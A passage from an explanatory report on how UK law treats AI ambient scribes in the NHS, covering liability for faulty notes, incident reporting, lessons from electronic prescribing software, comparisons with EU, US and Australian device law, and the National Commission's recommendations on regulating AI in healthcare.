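The letter also announces national support, which will start with outpatient clinics and later extend to other kinds of care. The support includes help with introducing the software and changing how staff work, commercial guidance and a common way of measuring benefits. Trusts that have already used scribes successfully will help set up a centre of excellence. TORTUS says the national money does not cover software licences, and that the King's Fund, a health think tank, recommended in July that national funding should also pay for the technology.

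NHS England's safety materials are behind schedule. It still promises templates for hazard logs and safety cases in early 2026 in its guidance for technology leaders, but on its page about adopting scribes, last edited in May, it schedules further guidance for 2026 and 2027. Hospitals that follow the instruction to move quickly may therefore have to write these documents before the national templates are available.

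### Who is liable when a note harms a patient

In a version of the earlier case where the scribe is not a medical device, a hospital consultant approves the note without noticing that the penicillin allergy is missing. Another doctor then relies on the note when prescribing penicillin.

The consultant had a duty to check the note before anyone relied on it. Approving the note does not automatically make her negligent, because a court would ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have spotted the omission. Her defence would be weaker if the hospital had never approved the scribe. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells professionals to check for that approval before using a scribe.

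The hospital trust has a "non-delegable" duty of care, so it remains responsible for a patient's treatment even when it gives part of the work to someone else. NHS England's guidance describes this duty mainly as a fallback for cases where nobody can establish who else is liable or where the supplier lacks enough cover. But the guidance bases the duty on the trust's control over the patient's treatment, which exists from the start, so the patient would normally claim against the trust. A GP practice is in a similar position.

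The trust could then try to recover its costs from the supplier, but its chances would depend heavily on the contract. The contract should state who is responsible for what, and what happens if the hospital customises the product. For example, if the hospital had written its own note template and left out the allergy field, the supplier would blame the template.

Nobody can predict the result of a claim with much confidence. *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS*, an overview by the law firm Ashfords, finds little case law on who is liable for claims involving scribes, and NHS England calls the area "largely uncharted". The National AI Commission, which advises the government on future rules, agreed at its second meeting that unclear liability was a significant barrier to using AI in healthcare. In September 2026 NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England,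 published guidance on how its indemnity schemes apply to AI. The guidance should help trusts understand their cover, but a court would still have to decide how to divide the blame.

### Whether responsibility has shifted

The RCP argues that under the MHRA's decision "responsibility will fall more heavily on individual clinicians and trusts", instead of being shared within the device framework. This is true of the work of finding and correcting faults, but much less true of liability to patients.

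Before July 2026, clinicians had to check their notes, and trusts owed a duty of care and had to comply with DCB0160. NHS England warned in June 2025 that the organisation or clinician using a non-compliant scribe would be liable. The new guidance has reduced that liability in one respect, because a trust no longer breaks NHS England's rules by using a plain summariser without Class I status.

The supplier's position has changed more, because it no longer has a device maker's duties when something goes wrong. A trust now has to secure similar commitments in its contract. A large trust may manage this, but a GP practice has little bargaining power and may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

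The effect on individual clinicians is indirect. Their duty is the same, but if they miss an error, somebody else is less likely to find its cause. Most suppliers were moving from Class I, where no outside body had checked their work either, so the shift was smaller than it looks in TORTUS's comparison of scribes that are not devices with Class IIa scribes.

### Where staff can report a faulty note

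NHS staff normally record safety incidents in their organisation's own system, which passes the reports to a national database called Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). The NHS Standard Contract requires trusts to use LFPSE. NHS England's definition of a reportable event includes a problem with AI that could affect a clinical decision or a patient's care, so staff can report a missing allergy whether or not the scribe is a medical device, but the other reporting routes depend on the scribe's legal status.

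| | Scribe that is a device | Scribe that is not a device |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff report through LFPSE? | Yes | Yes |
| Can they use the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme? | Yes | No |
| Must the supplier report serious incidents to the MHRA? | Yes, within fixed deadlines | No |
| What makes the supplier investigate and correct a fault? | Device law, as well as DCB0129 and the contract | DCB0129 and the contract |
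| Who warns other hospitals? | The supplier must, and NHS England can issue a national alert | The supplier may have to under its contracts, and NHS England can issue a national alert |

TORTUS tells buyers that there is "no statutory reporting route" for a scribe that is not a device. That may be accurate, since the duty to use LFPSE comes from a contract, but a hospital can still report through LFPSE.

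The quality of the reports is a bigger problem. When HSSIB investigated electronic prescribing software, it searched LFPSE and found 127 reports that attributed an incident to the software. Many had unanswered questions or unclear descriptions, so they showed little about what the software had done. HSSIB noted that staff may not realise at the time that software contributed to an incident. Staff are especially likely to miss this when a scribe has left something out.

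The Yellow Card scheme did no better. The MHRA told HSSIB that it had received no reports through the scheme about prescribing software, even though some of that software's functions can count as a medical device. Losing access to the scheme therefore matters less to hospitals in practice than the table suggests. Losing the supplier's duty to report matters more, because a supplier with many customers is better placed than any one hospital to see a pattern.

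A national warning about a fault in prescribing systems can take years. Some hospitals' records listed patients with penicillin allergies as allergic to penicillamine, a different drug that was near penicillin in alphabetical menus. Doctors then prescribed penicillin-based antibiotics to some of these patients, who had life-threatening reactions, and at least one died. A hospital pharmacist reported the problem in 2019, but NHS England did not issue a national alert until 2025.

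### What happened with electronic prescribing

HSSIB's May 2026 report is the best available evidence of how well the NHS standards work when device law does not apply. Hospitals use electronic prescribing software to order medicines and record each dose. According to the MHRA, many of these products may fall outside the definition of a device. Their suppliers and the hospitals that use them must still comply with DCB0129 and DCB0160.

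HSSIB found that nobody was enforcing either standard nationally. NHS England received no information on whether trusts complied and took no action if they didn't. Some of its staff thought enforcement was the CQC's job. The CQC told investigators that it did not enforce the standards. It said it might confirm that a hospital had a safety case but was unlikely to have the technical skills to assess it.

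Suppliers on the national buying framework for prescribing software assessed themselves against its requirements, and the framework's operator did not verify their answers. Investigators found that people still assumed a listed product was good or safe. NHS England's scribe registry also relies on self-certification, so hospitals could easily make the same mistake.

That left the checking to individual trusts, and some lacked the staff or expertise. Some suppliers cited confidentiality and refused to share safety documents before the trust signed a contract. Others did not offer an updated safety case after an upgrade. One clinical safety officer said hospitals often have no leverage to demand compliance once they have bought the software. In HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* (2026), the senior investigator Clare Crowley calls the checking complex and resource-intensive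 and says not all trusts can do it robustly.

Local changes to the software caused further problems. Several suppliers told HSSIB that they were responsible for safety only until a hospital configured the product. In an earlier case, a trust had adapted its adult prescribing system for children without fully understanding the hazards, and a four-year-old girl received ten times the intended dose of a blood-thinning drug on five occasions. A scribe's note template is much simpler than a prescribing system, but a hospital that changes one could face the same dispute over who should have tested it.

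The comparison is inexact because prescribing software can cause harm more directly than a scribe that drafts notes, and HSSIB examined only acute hospitals. But scribes may be harder to supervise in some ways, because their models can change every month and many buyers are GP practices with fewer specialists than a hospital.

On this evidence, the NHS standards can replace some of what Class I status required before a scribe went on sale. In both systems, a supplier has to analyse the risks and document its safety measures, and no outside body routinely reviews the work. The standards are a poor substitute once the scribe is in use, because they give no regulator the MHRA's power to demand an investigation, and a hospital's contract does nothing to protect patients at other hospitals. NHS England could reduce this gap by requiring suppliers on its registry to report serious faults to it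 and to all their NHS customers.

Some suppliers of prescribing software develop their products to medical device standards without registering them as devices. HSSIB encouraged others to do the same. A hospital could ask a scribe supplier to meet these standards without requiring the supplier to claim a medical purpose.

Enforcement of the NHS standards may also improve. HSSIB recommended that the CQC include compliance with DCB0160 in its new inspection frameworks, but only for prescribing software. NHS England is reviewing both safety standards and has to decide which of its wider information standards to reissue, because the existing notices expire after July 2027. Under the amended law, suppliers as well as trusts will have to comply with the new notices and could face penalties if they don't. However, HSSIB could not establish how anyone would monitor compliance.

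## How other laws answer the question and what the UK plans to change

British law on scribes may soon change. The MHRA intends to consult by spring 2027 on when software counts as a medical device. Regulators abroad broadly agree with the MHRA about scribes that only summarise, but disagree more about scribes that suggest diagnoses.

The table compares three scribes that Dr Anand could have used for Martin Cole's appointment. One writes a summary for her to check. The other two also suggest diabetes, but only one of them shows her the symptoms and the guideline behind the suggestion. Most of the answers in the table are probable rather than certain.

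| Where | Summary only | Diagnosis with reasons shown | Diagnosis without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Not a device | Device, probably Class IIa | Device, almost certainly Class IIa |
| Northern Ireland and the EU | Arguably not a device, but less settled | Device, Class IIa or higher | Device, Class IIa or higher |
| United States | Normally not a device | Possibly not a device | Device |
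| Australia | Not a device if it interprets nothing | Device, possibly exempt from registration | Device, possibly exempt from registration |

### Northern Ireland and the EU

The MHRA's scribe guidance covers only Great Britain. Northern Ireland applies EU Regulation 2017/745, so a supplier can't rely on the guidance's Example 2, the plain summariser, when selling to a hospital in Belfast.

Under both UK and EU law, the basic test is whether the maker intends a medical purpose. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents all the EU member states, advises on how to apply this test to software in *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025), which is not legally binding. Under the guidance, as under *Snitem*, software that only stores or transmits data is not a device, but this does not settle whether a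 summariser is one. The maker of a summariser can argue, much as in Britain, that its purpose is administrative, despite the apparent push in Europe towards treating scribes as devices.

The two laws differ more once a scribe counts as a device. Great Britain still uses the older European rules, under which most software is in Class I unless it allows direct diagnosis or monitoring. The EU has since adopted Rule 11, which puts software in Class IIa if it provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The trade association COCIR points out that only Class I devices are self-certified, so under Rule 11 most medical software must go to an outside body.

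In Great Britain, a tool that suggests drugs for a condition the doctor has already diagnosed is apparently Class I, because it doesn't make a diagnosis. In Northern Ireland it would be at least Class IIa, because Rule 11 also covers treatment decisions. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is probably Class IIa in Great Britain, regardless of which disease it might miss. In Northern Ireland the maker would have to consider how much harm a wrong decision could do, so a scribe for emergency departments, where chest pain may be a heart attack, could be in a higher class than one for a skin clinic.

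A summariser would also be unlikely to stay in Class I if a European regulator decided it was a device, because doctors use notes to make decisions. Northern Ireland therefore has no easy equivalent of the self-declared status that NHS England used to require for summarisers.

EU law is probably looser on marketing, since the claim in Example 7 is unlikely to be enough after the CJEU's wristband ruling.

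Rule 11 may change. The European Commission proposed a revision on 16 December 2025, and deGRANDSON, a consultancy that advises device makers, expects it to move the vast majority of medical software into Class I. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. If the forecast is right, Northern Ireland could go from having stricter classes than Great Britain to looser ones.

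### Selling in Belfast and Birmingham

A company can sell a plain summariser in Great Britain without registering it as a device, but it needs a separate written assessment under EU law before selling it in Northern Ireland. If the scribe is a device under EU law, it will probably need a CE mark and a certificate from a notified body, the EU's equivalent of a British approved body. A company based in Great Britain would also need a representative in Northern Ireland or the EU.

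The company could then have trouble keeping the two markets separate. To sell the scribe as a device in Belfast, it has to give the scribe a medical purpose. If it states that purpose on a website that English hospitals also read, the scribe may become a device in Great Britain too, as in Example 7. Separate brochures might avoid this, but it would be simpler to sell the same CE-marked product in both markets, because Great Britain recognises the CE mark for now. But a UKCA certificate, such as the one TORTUS holds, does not by itself allow a device to be sold in Northern Ireland.

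A supplier that also sells in Dublin has to consider the EU's AI Act. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe has warned that draft guidelines on high-risk AI don't make clear whether a device that combines fixed rules with AI counts as AI as a whole or only in some components. This question will apply to many scribes that are devices, such as those that use a fixed checklist alongside a language model.

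### The United States

American law is looser than British law on decision support, because Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition of a device in 2016. To be excluded, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline. Its recommendations must be for a health professional, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each one independently, without relying mainly on the software.

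The two scribes that suggest diabetes differ on the last condition. One lists Cole's thirst, tiredness and disturbed nights and links them to a guideline, so Dr Anand can judge the suggestion herself and the scribe may fall outside device law. The other displays only "type 2 diabetes", so she can't judge the suggestion and the scribe is a device. British law has no such exception for software that shows the basis for its suggestions.

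The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its approach to decision support software in January 2026. It said it generally would not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions is less likely to qualify, because the doctor has no time to review the reasons for the recommendation.

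The American test has a weakness when applied to language models, because a model can produce a convincing list of reasons that does not necessarily show how it arrived at the diagnosis. Dr Anand could check that thirst is a symptom of diabetes without learning why the model gave diabetes rather than another explanation. The test also assumes that doctors will use the chance to check, and the MHRA makes the same assumption about summaries.

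A plain summariser is normally not a medical device in the United States either, because its maker intends it for documentation and not for diagnosis or treatment.

### Australia

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) has specifically addressed what it calls "digital scribes". In guidance from 2025, the TGA treated a scribe as outside device law if it only transcribes or translates, without analysing or interpreting the conversation. A scribe is a device if it proposes a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician did not state.

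Many summarisers fall between those two descriptions. Every summariser interprets the conversation to some extent, and a strict reader could conclude that this makes it a device. The more natural reading is that the TGA is concerned with clinical interpretation, which would give the same answer as in Britain. Still, suppliers have more certainty in Britain, because the MHRA explicitly names summaries.

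Australian law on scribes that suggest diagnoses falls between British and American law. It treats such a scribe as a device, but exempts some decision support software from registration if the software leaves the clinical judgement to a health professional. Makers of exempt products must still meet basic safety requirements and report serious incidents. The United States has no such middle category for software that falls outside the device definition, and Great Britain has no general exemption like Australia's.

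### The National Commission and the July letter

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare on 26 September 2025 to advise on what should replace the present rules. The commission has no statutory powers. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, a hospital eye specialist and professor of regulatory science, and its deputy chair is Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England.

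In *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, the launch announcement, the government said that regulatory uncertainty was holding back AI note-takers and that the Commission would look at speeding up access to them. The announcement promised safe access, but it presented the rules as the obstacle and did not address whether the notes were accurate enough.

In their joint letter of 29 July 2026, published by NHS England, Thompson and Tallon wrote that the scribe guidance reflected the Commission's recommendation for "a clear, risk-proportionate approach". The Commission did not publish its recommendations until 10 September.

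The most likely explanation is that the MHRA already had the Commission's advice. On its page about the Commission's remit, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, the MHRA asked the Commission to advise on interim guidance and gave ambient voice technology as the example. The Commission's *Summary minutes* for December 2025 show that it planned monthly meetings only until May 2026, so it had probably settled most of its views by July.

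But Thompson and Tallon did not say where the recommendation appeared, so a hospital manager reading the letter could not tell whether the Commission had specifically agreed to leave summarisers outside device law or had only endorsed a general principle. The difference matters because, under the July guidance, whether a scribe is a device depends on the maker's purpose, not the risk.

### What the Commission recommended

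The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) made 44 recommendations. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* explains that the first 23 cover regulation over a product's life, the next 11 the responsibilities of everyone who makes or uses it, and the last 10 transparency and predictable rules.

The proposal most directly relevant to scribes is to regulate only the medical functions of a multi-function product. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* says this echoes the trade association's own position on scribes. The "generated insights" button in Example 6 could then need certification while the summariser beside it did not. *Snitem* already allows makers to separate software modules, so the proposal would mainly clarify an existing option.

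The Commission also wants clearer rules on when administrative tools and some low-risk decision support are not devices. Such rules could confirm the July guidance's position on summaries. They could also exclude some scribes that give advice from the definition of a device, which would bring Britain's rules closer to those of the United States.

Other recommendations would make the rules stricter. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission found many AI products are self-declared as Class I, leaving their risks and benefits to patients poorly understood. The Commission thinks some of these products may need more than self-registration before hospitals use them. This supports TORTUS's criticism of Class I, but it doesn't establish that every summariser should be in Class IIa.

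The evidence the Commission collected explains why it recommended loosening some rules and tightening others. According to techUK, two-thirds of industry respondents said the present framework restricts innovation. HTN reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the framework was sufficient to ensure standards of safety and performance. Both complaints can be right, because a rule can create paperwork for a careful company without showing how often its product makes mistakes.

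### Trials, monitoring and planned changes

The Commission recommended that new AI models start with a limited authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use the model under close supervision while its maker collected evidence for a fuller authorisation.

This would suit the agent in Example 8, which orders tests without asking a doctor. It might begin in two or three hospitals, with a clinician confirming every order, and gain more independence only if clinicians rarely had to correct it. HTN reports that the Commission wants partner hospitals to first show that they are ready to use AI safely.

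The Commission also recommended continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use. Makers would have clear ways to report declining performance, the public could search for safety information about a particular device, and companies that broke the rules could face fines. For scribes, the value of monitoring would depend on what makers have to measure. A count of reported incidents would miss most omissions, but a regular audit of notes against recordings could find them if the hospital had kept the recordings.

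Another recommendation concerns predetermined change control plans, in which a maker and its regulator agree in advance which changes the maker may make and how it will test them. Suppose a certified scribe suggests diagnoses and its maker wants to replace the language model every three months. The plan could require each new model, before release, to match the old one on a fixed set of consultations and stay within a limit on missed allergies. The maker would not need a new assessment for each replacement. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, reports that the FDA already uses such plans and that the European Commission has proposed a similar approach.

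These measures would have little effect on plain summarisers under current law. The monitoring, staged authorisations and change plans are for medical devices, so a company whose scribe is not a device could still replace its language model without telling the MHRA.

Some of the wider recommendations could help its users. The Commission wants contracts to state which safety measures the maker and the hospital will each carry out, and wants healthcare providers to train their staff. According to techUK's summary, nobody should be responsible for something they cannot understand, control or act on. That principle would be hard to meet with scribes, because a GP can control whether she signs a note but not when the supplier updates the model.

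### Which changes could move the July line

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), but this did not change the law. According to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), the government acknowledged in its response that the present framework was not designed for modern AI and is no longer fully fit for purpose.

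The most important commitment for scribes is the consultation due by spring 2027. Burges Salmon lists four proposals for it: clearer rules on when software is a device, possible exclusions for certain products, new risk classes, and a revised approach to intended purpose that takes account of "functionality, design and context of use".

The last of these could most affect where the July guidance draws the line. If function counted for more than marketing, the identical scribes in Examples 2 and 7 would probably have the same status. Companies would also find it harder to build a diagnosis feature and call it an administrative tool. British law would then be closer to the CJEU's wristband ruling, which could help suppliers that sell in both Great Britain and Northern Ireland.

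"Context of use" could instead bring some summarisers back into device law. A summary that a doctor checks straight after a quiet appointment is safer than one that a locum signs at the end of a long shift, and regulators could treat that difference as relevant. But a maker can't easily predict how busy its customers will be. A rule that made a scribe's legal status depend on each clinic's workload would be almost impossible to apply, so the government would do better to use context to set safety requirements.

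An exclusion written into law would instead protect ordinary summarisers from a later change in the MHRA's interpretation, and from a court that read "medical purpose" more broadly. The wording would matter, because an exclusion for "summarising" alone might cover a scribe that saves notes nobody has checked, which the July guidance does not clearly permit.

The table shows which steps have dates. The dates come from Burges Salmon, Gowling WLG and Gazeta News' *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026), a Brazilian report on Tallon's interview with Reuters.

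| Step | Date | Could it change which scribes are devices? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidance on planned changes to AI devices | By the end of December 2026 | No |
| Preliminary implementation plan | By the end of 2026 | No |
| Consultation on the definition, classes and intended purpose | By spring 2027 | Not by itself, but it will contain the proposals |
| Full implementation plan | By spring 2027 | No, but it should give a timetable |
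| Regulations to change the definition and classes | No date yet | Yes |
| Staged authorisation and stronger enforcement powers | No date yet | No |

Gowling WLG expects the government to change the definitions and classification rules through secondary legislation, which does not need an Act of Parliament. Until those regulations take effect, the UK MDR 2002 and the MHRA's July reading of it still apply.

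Parliament is also considering a health bill that could change who checks devices. Arnold & Porter reports that the bill would allow a licensing system for devices, including software, in which the MHRA might assess products itself instead of relying on approved bodies. It leaves the details to later regulations. Direct licensing could help if too few approved bodies can assess software, but the MHRA would need enough specialists to do the work.

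The MHRA has also opened a third phase of its AI Airlock to test ways of monitoring devices after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). If any scribe makers take part, this phase could provide practical evidence on how to measure errors in scribes.

The consultation on the new line is due to open before HSSIB reports on scribes in hospitals, which it does not expect to do until summer 2027. Doctors and patient groups may therefore have to respond to the proposals without HSSIB's evidence on harm, although the government could still use the findings when it drafts the regulations.
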